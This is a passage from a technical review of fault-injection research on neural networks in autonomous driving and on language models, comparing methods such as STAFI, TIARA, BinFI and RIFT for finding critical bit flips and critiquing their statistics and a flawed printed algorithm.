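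This is good evidence that small perception errors can defeat a learned planner, but weaker evidence for the search. Hanselmann and colleagues compare the search with the single most likely set of mistakes and do not report how many collisions a few hundred random sets would cause in each scene. The test was also open-loop. The planner proposed a path for the next three seconds, and the program checked it against a recording in which nobody could react. In a real drive, the next camera frame might have corrected the mistake.

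*Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* (Nascimento, Shimanuki and colleagues, 2026; first posted in 2025) compares missing and false objects directly. It uses "hallucination" for any false perception that reaches the control software, whatever caused it. The simulated car has to cross a street at a junction without traffic lights while five other cars with right of way approach from the left. The researchers tested 200 combinations of error type, setting, probability and persistence, running each about 50 times. They ran 18,356 simulations in total, including 8,695 baseline runs.

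| Injected error | Odds of a collision compared with the baseline |
|---|---|
| A real vehicle is missing | 5.20 |
| Part of the view is blocked | 4.92 |
| All positions are rotated by 5° to 25° | 2.52 |
| A false vehicle appears | 2.23 |
| Perception is 0.29 or 0.58 seconds late | 1.81 |
| All distances are wrong by the same proportion | 1.46 (not statistically significant) |

Collisions occurred in only about 1% of baseline runs, so these odds ratios are close to ratios of probabilities. Individual faults differed widely from the averages. A rotation of 25° to the right raised the odds sevenfold, while rotations to the left had no clear effect. Removing or inventing the first crossing car raised the odds sixfold, but doing the same with the third car reduced them to a quarter. Nascimento and colleagues attribute such differences to the layout of this one junction and its traffic, so the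 ranking may not hold elsewhere.

They also report that the average closest distance to another car fell from 8.62 to 7.02 metres when they injected errors, but the errors cannot explain all of this fall. In half of the combinations, a random draw at the start of each run decided whether a permanent error would occur, with a probability of 1%, 5%, 10%, 25% or 50%, so on average only about 18% of those runs contained an error. If the rest behaved like the baseline, the average could fall by at most 18% of 8.62 metres, or about 1.6 metres, even if the closest distance in every affected run were zero. The reported fall for permanent errors is 1.73 metres, so the baseline runs must have differed from the others in some further way.

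The collision results look more reliable because the odds of a collision rose with the error probability. At probabilities of 1% and 5%, the odds did not differ significantly from the baseline, but at 50% they were 8.5 times as high. Many runs with a permanent error setting contained no error, so the odds ratios probably understate the danger of an error that does occur.

Nascimento and colleagues sampled a fixed grid of conditions and did not use results to choose the next test, so their study provides no evidence for or against guided search. It does offer a simple rule that a guided search should have to beat, which is to remove the nearest crossing car just as the vehicle chooses its gap.

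## Searching for bit flips in a driving network and testing them in closed loop

*Strategic Resilience Evaluation of Neural Networks within Autonomous Vehicle Software* (Schmedding, Schowitz and colleagues, 2024) examines how flipped bits inside a network affect the whole car. The researchers corrupted the stored weights of two driving networks and let each network drive in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. One was Learning by Cheating (LBC), a research network meant to drive without human supervision. It takes the image from a front camera, the car's speed and a command such as "turn left", and predicts five points for the car to steer through. The other was OpenPilot's Supercombo.

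### Ranking weights by Taylor importance

Each fault consisted of two flipped bits in a single 32-bit weight. The researchers changed the weight before the drive began and left it changed until the end. To choose weights, they ran real driving footage through each network and ranked the weights by Taylor importance, the score (*gw*)² described earlier, where *g* is the slope for weight *w*. The formula comes from pruning, which shrinks a network by deleting the weights that contribute least. A weight of 0.5 with a slope of 0.2 scores 0.01, while a weight of 0.05 with the same slope scores 0.0001, so pruning would delete the smaller weight first. Fault injection starts with the highest-scoring weights instead, which were mostly in the early layers of both networks.

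Schmedding and colleagues count 5.77 billion possible double flips for Supercombo and 21.1 billion for LBC. Both figures are double the correct totals because they count each pair of bits twice, once in each order. A 32-bit weight contains 496 pairs, not 992, so the correct totals are about 2.9 billion and 10.5 billion. Zhao and colleagues cite the same study for a figure of more than 53 billion, which matches neither network. With the corrected total for Supercombo, trying every pair at each of 6,000 time steps would take about 33 million years instead of 600 million, so exhaustive testing is still impossible.

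The researchers compared faults at 1,000 randomly chosen sites with faults in the 500 and the 50 highest-ranked weights. Every drive used the same curved road, cloudy weather, starting point and random seed. LBC had no car ahead, so its only possible hazard was leaving the lane.

| Network and weights chosen | Unsafe gap | Lane departure | Collision | Control returned to driver |
|---|---|---|---|---|
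| LBC, golden run | – | 0% | 0% | – |
| LBC, random | – | 5.9% | 5.9% | – |
| LBC, top 500 | – | 12% | 12% | – |
| LBC, top 50 | – | 14% | 14% | – |
| OpenPilot, golden run | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| OpenPilot, random | 2.0% | 0.6% | 0.1% | 21.4% |
| OpenPilot, top 500 | 3.3% | 8.8% | 0.3% | 21.0% |
| OpenPilot, top 50 | 7.9% | 16.3% | 0.5% | 18.3% |

In LBC, choosing from the top 50 weights raised the hazard rate by a factor of 2.4. In OpenPilot, the share of drives with at least one hazard rose almost ninefold, from 2.6% to 22.7%. The comparison is fairer than most because the methods differ only in how they choose the weight. The ranking also takes little computation, since it needs gradients from recorded footage but no simulated drives.

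The number format may explain much of the LBC result. Two random bits out of 32 include the top exponent bit 6.25% of the time. If flipping that bit makes the network fail in almost any weight, and the other bits rarely matter, random injection should cause hazards in about 6% of drives, close to the observed 5.9%. If two bits per weight were dangerous, the rate would be 12.3%, roughly what the ranked weights produced. When Schmedding and colleagues varied the number of flips in the top 500 weights, single flips in exponent bits caused the most hazards, followed by triple flips, double flips and single flips in fraction bits, an order that fits the same explanation. Always flipping the top exponent bit of a random weight might have beaten the ranking in LBC, but the researchers did not test this.

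Few hazards in OpenPilot ended in a collision. Only one of the 1,000 random faults caused one, so the collision rates are too low to compare usefully. OpenPilot's safety checks often returned control to the driver first, usually because the planner could not find a workable path. These planner alerts appeared in 19.8% of the random drives but only 4.0% of the top-50 drives. Schmedding and colleagues conclude that the ranking finds faults harder for the checks to detect. But the three alert types they list account for only 8.3% of the top-50 drives, while control returned to the driver in 18.3%, so the causes of many handovers are unclear. Counting a handover as a success also assumes that the driver is ready to take over.

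### Other roads, other weather and range limits

LBC has no such checks, and all its hazards in these tests ended in collisions. To protect it, Schmedding and colleagues added Ranger, a method that limits each layer's activations to the range seen in fault-free drives. For example, if a layer normally produces values between 0 and 6 and a fault produces 10^30, Ranger replaces it with 6. They set the limits using drives in cloudy weather, then tested the top-500 faults on a curved road, a straight road and a turn at an intersection, in cloudy, rainy, wet and sunset conditions. Ranger reduced the harm on all three roads and in all four conditions, especially in cloudy weather, perhaps because the limits came from cloudy drives.

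Ranger's effect depended on where the fault was. In a closer study of four corrupted LBC networks, faults in layers 10 and 30 caused an accident in every drive without Ranger and in none with it. A fault in layer 37 caused an accident in every drive with or without Ranger, and with a fault in layer 38, Ranger reduced the accident rate only from 84.7% to 78.4%. Near the end of the network, a value clipped to its limit can pass almost directly into the steering points, and that limit may be far from the correct value.

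Some faults cause harm only in particular situations. LBC has a separate final layer for each driving command, so a corrupted weight in the left-turn layer has no effect until the car turns left. In one such test, only one of the five predicted points was wrong, but the car took the corner too wide and hit a wall.

### A search scored by the predicted path

Taylor importance identifies weights that affect the network's accuracy, but not which of their bits would make the car speed up or swerve. Zhao and colleagues developed STAFI (SpatioTemporal-Aware Fault Injection) to choose which bits to flip and when. They withdrew their paper on 20 April 2026 because of problems in its injection protocol and timing analysis. The method is still worth explaining, but all its results need confirmation, especially those about timing.

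The search for bits works on recorded driving footage:

1. Rank Supercombo's weights by Taylor importance and keep the top 100.
2. Choose the behaviour to cause. For acceleration, the score is the increase in the distance that the network predicts the car will travel. For steering, it is the sideways shift of the predicted path.
3. Flip one candidate bit, record the score and restore the bit. Repeat this for every candidate.
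4. Keep the flip with the highest score and search again with that bit still flipped, until there are two flips.

As an invented example, suppose a network predicts the distance travelled in the next two seconds as *x* = 20*a* + 8*b* + 4*c*. The weights are *a* = 1.5, *b* = −0.5 and *c* = 0.75, so the prediction is 29 metres. If the true distance is 28 metres, the slopes of the absolute error are 20, 8 and 4, and the Taylor scores are 900, 16 and 9. The two highest-scoring weights, *a* and *b*, make up the shortlist. The candidate bits in each are the sign bit and the lowest exponent bit. Flipping that exponent bit doubles or halves the weight.

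| Bit flipped | Round 1: prediction (change from 29 m) | Round 2, with the sign of *b* already flipped |
|---|---|---|
| Sign of *a* | −31 m (−60) | −23 m (−52) |
| Lowest exponent bit of *a* | 14 m (−15) | 22 m (−7) |
| Sign of *b* | 37 m (+8) | – |
| Lowest exponent bit of *b* | 25 m (−4) | 41 m (+12) |

The first round keeps the sign flip in *b*. Although *a* has by far the higher Taylor score, both of its flips shorten the predicted path, so they would make the car brake. In the second round, flipping the lowest exponent bit of *b* becomes useful. This flip doubles *b*, which shortened the path while *b* was negative but lengthens it now that *b* is positive. The search ends with *b* = 1.0 and a prediction of 41 metres.

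Zhao and colleagues found that the search rarely chose the lower fraction bits, so they limited it to the upper 16 bits of each weight. This leaves 1,600 candidates in the first round. Choosing two flips one at a time takes about 3,200 tests, compared with 1.28 million to test every pair, but it can miss two flips that are dangerous together and do little on their own.

### Choosing the moment

Zhao and colleagues chose the timing of the faults using System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), a hazard analysis method. The engineer starts from the accidents to avoid, lists the vehicle states that could lead to them, and works out when an ordinary control action would cause such a state. For example, accelerating is normally safe, but not when the car is close behind a slower one. *Experimental Resilience Assessment of An Open-Source Driving Agent* (Rubaiyat, Qin and Alemzadeh, 2018) had already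 used STPA to guide the injection of sensor faults into OpenPilot.

STAFI turns the analysis into three rules for when to trigger a fault. It triggers an acceleration fault when the time gap to the car ahead falls below a threshold, such as 2.5 seconds, and the car is closing in. It triggers a left-steering fault when the car is near the left edge of its lane and moving fast enough, and a right-steering fault under the same conditions near the right edge. The simulated drives began at 35 mph with a gap of 50 metres, or 3.2 seconds. At that speed, the first rule would apply once the gap fell below 39 metres. DriveFI also looks for moments with little safety margin, but it calculates the effect of each fault instead of following fixed rules.

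The first rule triggers the fault under conditions that closely resemble the hazard the fault is meant to cause. Schmedding and colleagues define an unsafe gap by the same two conditions, a short time gap and a higher speed than the car ahead. If Zhao and colleagues used the same definition, their trigger must have had a looser threshold than the hazard, because the fault-free drives produced no unsafe gaps. The fault then starts when the car is already close to a hazard, which shortens the measured time to the hazard even if the fault is no more severe.

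### How much came from the place and how much from the time

Zhao and colleagues tested STAFI in four scenarios: a curved road, a car ahead that slows down, a car ahead that stops and a vehicle that cuts in. They searched for five kinds of fault: acceleration, steering left, steering right, acceleration while steering left and acceleration while steering right. They ran 20 drives for each combination of scenario and fault, which made 400 simulations. The baselines flipped two random bits, or two bits from the 50 or 20 weights with the highest Taylor importance.

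| Timing | Bits chosen by | Unsafe gap | Lane departure | Forward collision | Side collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Golden run | – | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Random choice | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Taylor top 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Random | Taylor top 20 | 3% | 1% | 3% | 0% |
| Random | STAFI's bit search | 31% | 68% | 21.5% | 59% |
| Rules | Random choice | 0.5% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
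| Rules | Taylor top 50 | 0% | 1% | 0% | 0% |
| Rules | Taylor top 20 | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5% | 0% |
| Rules | STAFI's bit search | 42.25% | 76% | 24.5% | 61% |

Most of the increase came from choosing which bits to flip. With random timing, the bit search raised the rate of unsafe gaps from 0.5% to 31% and of lane departures from 1% to 68%. The timing rules then added 11 and 8 percentage points. They added nothing when the bits were chosen at random, because changing the timing of a harmless fault doesn't make it harmful. Their effect was only three points on forward collisions and two on side collisions, which could easily be chance in 400 drives.

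The experiment may understate the value of choosing when to inject a fault. The "random" times were all between 20 and 40 seconds into the drive, which the researchers chose because the car was then travelling fast and had closed in on the car ahead. A flipped weight also stays wrong, so a fault injected too early may still be present at the dangerous moment. Timing probably matters much more for the single-frame faults that DriveFI injects.

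The faults mostly had their intended effects. Those chosen to make the car accelerate led to unsafe gaps in 60% of drives and forward collisions in 43.75%, but never to a side collision. Those chosen to make it steer right caused it to leave its lane in every drive. So a score computed on recorded footage predicted, at least roughly, how the car would behave in closed loop.

### The factor of 29.56

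Zhao and colleagues claim that STAFI finds 29.56 times as many critical faults as the best baseline. This number comes from adding the two hazard rates for each method:

(42.25 + 76) / (3 + 1) = 29.56

The 1% in the denominator is no higher than in the golden runs. Subtracting it from both methods' totals gives 117.25/3, or a factor of about 39. The remaining 3% is only 12 of 400 drives, so a few more or fewer would change the factor considerably. The sum counts a drive with both hazards twice, so STAFI's total can exceed 100%.

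STAFI used the timing rules in this comparison, while the baseline used random timing. When both use random timing, the factor is (31 + 68)/4, or 24.75, so the rules contributed only another factor of about 1.2.

The factor compares the number of hazardous drives, not the number of different faults. On fixed footage, the search always returns the same two bits for a given behaviour, so unless the researchers varied the footage, their 400 drives tested only five pairs of bits. An engineer would still want to know about these pairs, but they are little help in estimating how many others exist.

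### Sign bits and the disagreement over Taylor ranking

The baselines were also limited to flipping sign bits, while STAFI's search could flip the more damaging exponent bits as well. Much of the difference may therefore come from the kind of bit rather than the search. A fairer baseline would have flipped random exponent bits in the same 100 weights, or the top exponent bit of each.

This probably also explains why the two studies disagree about Taylor ranking. In OpenPilot, Schmedding and colleagues found hazards in 22.7% of drives with faults in the top 50 weights. Zhao and colleagues also used the top 50 and found no more hazards than in the golden runs. Schmedding and colleagues flipped two bits anywhere in one weight, including exponent bits, whereas Zhao and colleagues flipped the signs of two weights. Schmedding and colleagues' faults were also present from the start of the drive,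 and the two studies used different scenarios.

Zhao and colleagues conclude that gradient-based ranking fails to identify the weights that matter for safety. Their results don't support this, because STAFI takes its 100 weights from the same ranking and finds very dangerous bits among them. The results fit the narrower conclusion that flipping the signs of highly ranked weights is seldom enough to endanger the car. A ranking only orders the weights, so even the top one may have a small effect. The researchers could have tested whether the ranking helps at all by running the same bit search on 100 randomly chosen weights.

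A smaller test used OpenPilot 0.10.3, a newer version with a redesigned network and 16-bit weights. It covered only acceleration faults, in two scenarios with 20 drives each. STAFI caused unsafe gaps in 35% of drives, lane departures in 50% and forward collisions in 27.5%. The Taylor top-50 baseline caused one lane departure in 40 drives and no unsafe gaps. Bit flips in 16-bit weights can still cause large errors, since flipping the top exponent bit of 0.5 gives 32,768. The new version therefore also has at least one dangerous pair of bits, but the test had a single target behaviour and may have covered only that pair.

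### Would the memory catch these faults?

Both studies chose double flips because common error-correcting memory can detect them but not repair them. *Aspis* (Schmedding, Yang and colleagues, 2024), a study of ways to protect important weights, explains that the memory then reports an uncorrectable error and the program stops. Stopping is dangerous in a moving car, but in these simulations the software instead keeps driving with a wrong weight. This can happen only if the memory lacks this protection or the software continues despite the error report. Without protection, single flips matter too, and Schmedding and colleagues found that single exponent flips caused the most hazards. None of this shows how often double flips occur in real memory.

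Another problem with STAFI's fault model is that the two flips can be in different weights. On the NVIDIA platform described earlier, a protected block holds only eight 32-bit weights, so the two flips could easily fall in different blocks, and the memory would then repair both. Two sign flips are always in different weights, so the memory would probably repair many of the baseline faults too. Allowing any two bits in Supercombo also greatly enlarges the fault space, to about 1.7 × 10^16 pairs.

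### From still images to a moving car

Closed-loop tests take a lot of computation, but judging faults by the network's output alone can be misleading. In *Deep Learning Accelerator in Loop Reliability Evaluation for Autonomous Driving*, Huang and Liu (2023) flipped random bits in the inputs, weights and intermediate values of a driving network and ran 100 missions in CARLA, on 25 routes in four kinds of weather. As the flips became more frequent, the error in the network's output grew smoothly, but the driving results changed much more sharply and varied widely between missions. Some missions failed even when flips were very rare. Huang and Liu note that mistaking a red light for green lowers a classifier's accuracy as much as mistaking green for red, but only the first mistake sends the car into crossing traffic.

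Earlier closed-loop experiments made random changes to weights. *AVFI* (2019) added noise to a driving network's weights in CARLA and counted traffic violations per kilometre. *Attacks and Faults Injection in Self-Driving Agents on the Carla Simulator* (Piazzesi, Hong and Ceccarelli, 2022) replaced weights in LBC with random values, and the car succeeded about as often as without faults. Such changes can be much milder than a flipped exponent bit, because the experimenter sets the range of the new values.

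In *Early Reliability Assessment of AI-based Automotive Systems*, Hegde, Selvaraj and colleagues (2026) used their method, TIARA, to test YOLOP, a network that detects lane lines, drivable areas and other road users. They flipped the most significant bit of each weight, which gave about 7.9 million faults, and measured how far each fault moved the detected lane centre in selected video frames. They then simulated the 1,000 worst faults in closed loop in each of nine scenarios, which covered a straight road, a winding road and a vehicle changing lanes, each in daylight, at night and in rain.

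The two stages took about 739 hours of computing per scenario, only 3.7 of them for the simulated drives. Simulating every fault at the speed of those drives would have taken about 29,000 hours, roughly 39 times as long, which agrees fairly well with the published saving of up to 43.2 times. The researchers also report that TIARA identified the most critical faults better than statistical fault injection did, and that tests with real hardware in the loop closely matched the simulations.

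About 0.2% to 0.9% of the faults were critical. The largest shift of the lane centre was 4 centimetres on the straight road, 50 centimetres on the winding road and 1.3 metres when another vehicle changed lanes. Most of the faults selected for simulation, which were the worst on still images, had a modest effect once the car was moving and could correct its course. In daylight, fewer than 10% of them caused a large steering deviation, such as one radian (57 degrees) at the steering wheel.

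TIARA probably leaves out some of the worst faults. Hegde and colleagues flipped only the most significant bit of a weight, which is the sign bit in the usual floating-point format. If YOLOP used that format, they tested no exponent flips. TIARA's first stage also rejects any fault that has no effect on the chosen frames, even if it would matter elsewhere on the road. Faults in layers 15 to 33 never moved the lane centre, partly because some of these layers detect objects and drivable areas, but the same faults could be critical in a car that also used YOLOP to decide when to brake.

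## Searches that score a neural network on its own

One simulated drive takes minutes, while a small object detector processes an image in a fraction of a second. Many researchers therefore test the neural network alone. They inject a fault, run the network on a set of images and class the fault as critical if an output changes or accuracy falls far enough. At this speed they can test hundreds of thousands of faults. On smaller networks they can also check a search's results against exhaustive injection, which is impossible for a complete driving system. But these tests don't show how a fault would affect the car's driving.

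### Finding the boundary between harmless and critical bits

*BinFI* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2019), an early search of this kind, used the order of the bits within a number. It injected faults into activations and assumed that error-correcting memory protects the weights. Each activation was a 32-bit fixed-point number with one sign bit, 21 bits for the whole-number part and 10 for the fraction. Flipping a given bit always changes the value by the same amount, from about 0.001 for the lowest bit to 1,048,576 for the highest bit below the sign.

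BinFI relies on larger errors at one point in a network usually causing larger errors in the output. A convolution multiplies the error by a weight, so doubling the error doubles its effect. Layers that replace negative values with zero, or keep only the largest of several values, can remove an error but cannot reverse which of two errors is larger. Functions that preserve order like this are called monotonic, and a chain of monotonic functions is also monotonic.

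If flipping one bit leaves the network's answer unchanged, flipping a lower bit should too, and if it changes the answer, flipping a higher bit should too. Each number then has a boundary between harmless and critical bits, which a binary search can find by repeatedly testing the middle remaining bit and ruling out half of the bits.

For example, suppose a number has eight bits, worth 128, 64, 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 and 1. All are 0, and the answer changes once the value rises by more than 20. The search first flips the bit worth 16. The answer stays the same, so the search classes the four lower bits as harmless without testing them. It then flips the bit worth 64, which changes the answer, so the bit worth 128 must be critical too. A third test shows that the bit worth 32 is also critical, so the search has classified all eight bits with three injections.

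BinFI searches the bits that hold 0 separately from those that hold 1, because in a positive number flipping a 0 raises the value and flipping a 1 lowers it. Whether an error matters can depend on its direction. Chen and colleagues give the example of a program that labels an image by finding the most similar labeled image. An error that makes the labeled image seem less similar can change the result, but one that makes it seem more similar cannot.

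They tested BinFI on eight models, with ten inputs each. For two steering networks, a fault was critical if it changed the steering angle by more than a threshold of 5, 30 or 60 degrees. For classifiers, it was critical if it caused a wrong label. On the steering networks and two classifiers of traffic signs and vehicles, BinFI found 99.56% of the critical bits that exhaustive injection found, with a precision of 99.63%. It needed about a fifth as many injections. On the image classifier AlexNet, for example, it used 217,562 instead of 1,111,970.

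With the same number of tests as BinFI, random injection found less than a fifth of the critical bits. With as many tests as exhaustive injection, it still found only about 63%, because it sometimes drew the same fault more than once. Drawing *n* times from *n* faults with repeats allowed misses about 1/e, or 37%, of them. Without repeats, random injection would have found all the critical bits. Avoiding repeats would have made little difference at the number of tests BinFI used, so repeats explain little of BinFI's advantage.

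The comparison counts bits that BinFI classified without testing, but for random injection it counts only the bits tested. A stronger baseline would also use the order of the bits. For example, it could estimate one boundary for a whole layer from a small random sample and classify every bit above it as critical. Chen and colleagues did not test such a rule.

Critical bits were also common in these experiments, making up 9% to 53% of the bits tested, depending on the network and the threshold. The number format probably explains much of this, since its highest bits are worth far more than a typical activation. When only the overall share of critical bits is needed, Chen and colleagues recommend random injection, which gave nearly the same accuracy with far fewer tests.

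BinFI saves more injections on wider numbers. In one test, it needed 3.6 times fewer injections than exhaustive testing for 16-bit numbers and 9.7 times fewer for 64-bit numbers. But it still has to search every number separately. One operation in the classifier VGG16 produces more than three million values, and Chen and colleagues estimated that exhaustive injection there would take more than 276,525 hours for a single image. Even if BinFI took a fifth of that time, it would need over six years, so they tested only the first 100 values. The boundaries BinFI finds also apply to only one image, because the activations change with every input.

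### Where the order breaks down

An error can spread along several paths whose effects partly cancel out. In an example from Chen and colleagues, the output error is 2 × max(*x* − 1, 0) − max(*x*, 0), where *x* is the error at the point of injection. An error of 2 leaves the output unchanged, while an error of 0.5 changes it by −0.5. After testing the larger error, BinFI would wrongly class the smaller one as harmless. Such reversals mostly affect small errors, which seldom change the answer, so recall stays high.

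Some layers, such as the local response normalisation that AlexNet originally used, are not monotonic. This layer scales each value according to its neighbours, so a larger input can produce a smaller output. With it, BinFI's recall was 98.8% but its precision fell to 76.4%, so almost a quarter of the bits it classed as critical were harmless. Most later networks instead use batch normalisation, which is monotonic after training.

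Perception networks can be harder to search than classifiers. *Evaluating Single Event Upsets in Deep Neural Networks for Semantic Segmentation* (Gutiérrez-Zaballa, Basterretxea and Echanobe, 2024) studies networks that assign a class, such as road or pedestrian, to every pixel. It warns that BinFI and several gradient-based methods do not transfer easily to such networks, because researchers designed these methods mainly for classifiers built from simple layers.

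### Searching for several flips at once

BinFI tests one fault at a time. Other searches look for a few bit flips in stored weights that together do the most damage. Progressive bit search starts by estimating how much each flip would change the network's error. It computes the gradient, which gives the slope of the error for each weight, and multiplies that slope by the change the flip would cause in the weight. Suppose an 8-bit weight has a scale factor of 0.01 and a slope of −0.4. If the weight is stored as 5, flipping its top bit gives −123, which lowers the weight by 1.28, so the error should rise by about 0.51. If it is stored as −3, the same flip gives 125, which raises the weight by 1.28. The error should then fall, so the search ignores this flip.

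As in STAFI's bit search, the program then measures the actual effect of the most promising flips, keeps the most damaging one and repeats, but it computes new slopes each time. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a case in which this method found 13 flips, among 93 million bits, that made an 8-bit version of the classifier ResNet-18 malfunction.

Slopes are more useful for 8-bit weights than for exponent flips, because a flip cannot make an 8-bit weight enormous. They can still mislead. If a neuron's input is negative and its layer replaces negative values with zero, the slope is zero, even though a large enough change in a weight could switch the neuron on. A search that measures only overall error also cannot target a particular kind of failure. Zhao and colleagues addressed this in STAFI by scoring each flip according to its effect on the predicted path.

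Evolutionary search treats a whole list of bit flips as one candidate, so it can keep two flips that do harm only together. GenBFA, an evolutionary method for language models, first narrows the search to weights selected by their size and gradient, according to *BitFlipScope* (2025), a study of how to locate bit-flip faults.

The same technique can search for designs that resist faults instead of for critical faults. *AFarePart* (2025) uses an evolutionary algorithm to assign a network's layers to several chips. It injects random bit flips each time it scores an assignment, and keeps the assignments that lose little accuracy.

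### Large weights in early layers

Galil, Kimhi and El-Yaniv (2025), in *Maximal Brain Damage Without Data or Optimization*, used a much simpler method that needs no search and no images. They ranked weights by absolute value and flipped the sign bits of the largest, since those weights change the most when their signs flip. Two chosen flips reduced the accuracy of the classifier ResNet-50 by 99.8%. Random sign flips usually had little effect, and many networks kept their accuracy even after 100,000 of them.

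The position of a weight can matter far more than its size. In the small classifier ShuffleNetV2, Galil and colleagues compared several parts of the network:

| Where they chose the largest weights | Accuracy lost after one flip | Accuracy lost after five flips |
|---|---|---|
| All layers | 0.13% | 0.39% |
| First ten layers | 93.9% | 99.8% |
| Last ten layers | 0.01% | 0.17% |

Early layers detect simple features such as edges, and every later layer depends on them. The researchers also flipped no more than one weight in each filter, the small group of weights that detects one feature, because two flips can cancel each other out. If a filter has weights of 2 and −2 and the pixels they multiply are both 0.5, the first flip lowers the output by 2 and the second raises it by 2.

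Galil and colleagues also ran one of the few guided tests of detection and segmentation networks. They tested Mask R-CNN and YOLOv8-seg, which find objects and mark their outlines. One or two sign flips in the backbone, the part of the network that extracts features from the image, were enough to collapse the detection scores of both.

This seems to conflict with the 2025 study by Ruospo and colleagues, in which no sign-bit fault in a small version of YOLO was unsafe. Their random sample covered about a quarter of all faults in the first layer, so it should have changed the sign of roughly 110 of that layer's 432 weights. It may still have missed a few sensitive weights, but that doesn't obviously explain the result. The older network may tolerate sign flips better, or the damage may not have shown up in the seven test images.

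A ranking of weights by size also depends on the number format. Gutiérrez-Zaballa and colleagues cite a study of networks with integer weights that found that the weights closest to zero were the most sensitive. Flipping the top bit changes every integer weight by the same amount, which is a much larger relative change for a small weight than for a large one.

### RIFT: learning which faults to combine

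RIFT, short for Reinforcement Learning-guided Intelligent Fault Targeting, combines a ranking of weights with reinforcement learning. In *RIFT*, Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque (2026) tested the method on three language models (GPT-2 Large, Llama 3.1 8B and DeepSeek-V2 7B) but no perception networks. The models had 8-bit weights and answered multiple-choice questions. Each fault flipped the top bit of one weight, and the aim was to find the smallest set of flips that made accuracy collapse. In a model with eight billion weights, there are about 3 × 10^47 ways to choose five such flips.

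RIFT first gives each weight *w*ᵢ a sensitivity score:

*S*ᵢ = *α*|*g*ᵢ|/‖*g*‖ + (1 − *α*)|*w*ᵢ|/‖*w*‖

Here *g*ᵢ is the weight's slope. The norm ‖*g*‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared slopes, and ‖*w*‖ is the same quantity for the weights. These norms put the two terms on a comparable scale. The score depends only on the slope when *α* = 1 and only on the weight's size when *α* = 0. RIFT also raises the score of weights in parts of memory that the chip uses heavily. The highest-scoring weights, up to several thousand, form the candidate set.

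The agent then builds a list of faults from this set:

1. Each training episode starts with an empty list. The current list is the state.
2. The agent adds one candidate to the list or removes one. It usually picks the action with the highest value in its table but sometimes picks one at random.
3. The program flips all the bits on the list and measures the model's accuracy.
4. The agent receives a reward based on the damage per fault, (1 − accuracy)/*n*, where *n* is the number of faults on the list.
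5. The agent updates its table and chooses the next action.

Being able to remove a fault from the list is useful because a flip that did harm on its own may become unnecessary once others are added. Progressive bit search, by contrast, keeps every flip it has chosen.

The table contains a value *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each list *s* and action *a* that the agent has tried. After each step, Q-learning changes this value to

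*Q*(*s*, *a*) + *η*[*r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

where *r* is the reward, *s′* is the new list, *η* is the learning rate and *γ* is the discount factor. The maximum covers all actions *a′* that are possible from the new list. Suppose the list contains fault A, and the agent adds fault B. Accuracy falls to 10%, so the damage per fault is 0.9/2 = 0.45. If the old value was 0.20, the best next value is 0.50, *η* is 0.5 and *γ* is 0.9, the new value is 0.20 + 0.5 × (0.45 + 0.45 − 0.20) = 0.55. The agent becomes more likely to add B to a list that contains only A.

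### How much reinforcement learning adds

Khalil and colleagues compared RIFT with four other methods and averaged the results over 15 runs:

| Method | Coverage | CPU hours | Test vectors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random injection | 65.3% | 1,000 | 120,000 |
| Ranking by weight size | 73.8% | 245 | 8,400 |
| Gradient selection | 79.2% | 198 | 6,100 |
| GenBFA | 84.6% | 388 | 4,700 |
| RIFT | 91.7% | 187 | 847 |

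A test vector is one fault scenario to inject. A scenario is critical if it lowers accuracy by more than 90%. Coverage is the share of critical scenarios that a method finds within 1,000 CPU hours. Calculating coverage requires knowing the total number of critical scenarios, but Khalil and colleagues do not explain how they determined it.

The total must come from a reference set much smaller than the whole fault space. Even if only single flips counted, 120,000 random tests would cover just 0.0015% of the top bits in a model with eight billion weights, so random injection could not find 65.3% of the critical ones. The reference set may be all the critical scenarios that the five methods found between them. If so, coverage can be used to compare the methods but not to estimate how many critical faults they all missed.

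Most of RIFT's advantage over random injection comes from ranking the weights. Gradient selection alone achieves about six times as much coverage per hour as random injection, and RIFT achieves 7.5 times as much. Compared with gradient selection, RIFT adds 12.5 percentage points of coverage, takes 11 fewer hours and produces a list of test vectors that is 86% shorter.

Reinforcement learning may not account for all of this improvement, because RIFT also uses a better ranking. In tests on Llama, critical sets averaged 7.1 flips with ranking by size alone, 6.4 with ranking by gradient and 5.0 with ranking by both. Khalil and colleagues did not test the combined ranking without the agent, which would have isolated the agent's contribution. When they tested the agent without the ranking, its sets still contained 47.3 flips after the usual 50 episodes, and it took 890 episodes to reach 5.2.

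The agent's table also limits what it can learn in 50 episodes. The agent starts one list per episode, so it can try at most 50 of the 1,000 candidates as a first action. The table stores each list separately, so experience with one list doesn't help the agent judge a similar one.

RIFT used 99% fewer test vectors than random injection, but its search took only 81% less time. RIFT took about 13 minutes per vector, compared with about 30 seconds for random injection, so the 847 vectors are probably the final product of a search that tested many more lists. A short list is still useful to an engineer who wants to repeat the tests on a slow circuit simulator.

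### An error in the printed algorithm

As printed, the algorithm in the DATE 2026 conference paper cannot produce these results. It defines the reward as −(1 − accuracy)/*n*, so greater damage gives a lower reward. It saves a new fault set only if the reward is lower than the best value so far, but that value starts at minus infinity. No reward can be lower, so the algorithm always returns an empty list. The same lines appear in the earlier preprint, *RIFT* (Khalil, Khaliq and Hoque, 2025).

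Starting at plus infinity would fix the saving step but not the learning. Q-learning maximizes reward, so an agent with this reward would learn to avoid damage. Removing the minus sign and saving the set with the highest reward would fix both.

Even then, dividing by the number of faults would reward the agent more for a harmless flip than for the collapse it is meant to find. Llama answered 69.9% of the questions correctly without faults, so a single harmless flip scores (1 − 0.699)/1, or about 0.30. Five flips that reduce accuracy to 0.18% score only 0.9982/5, or about 0.20. The published results must therefore come from a program that differs from the printed algorithm, and other researchers would need the code to repeat them.

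### RIFT's selective-protection result

Khalil and colleagues used the faults they found to decide which parts of memory to protect with error-correcting code. They compared this with protecting everything:

| Protection | Extra chip area | Critical faults covered | Coverage per unit of area |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selective ECC, guided by RIFT | 13.8% | 88.5% | 6.4 |
| ECC everywhere | 18.7% | 95.1% | 5.1 |
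| Three copies that vote | 205% | 99.2% | 0.5 |

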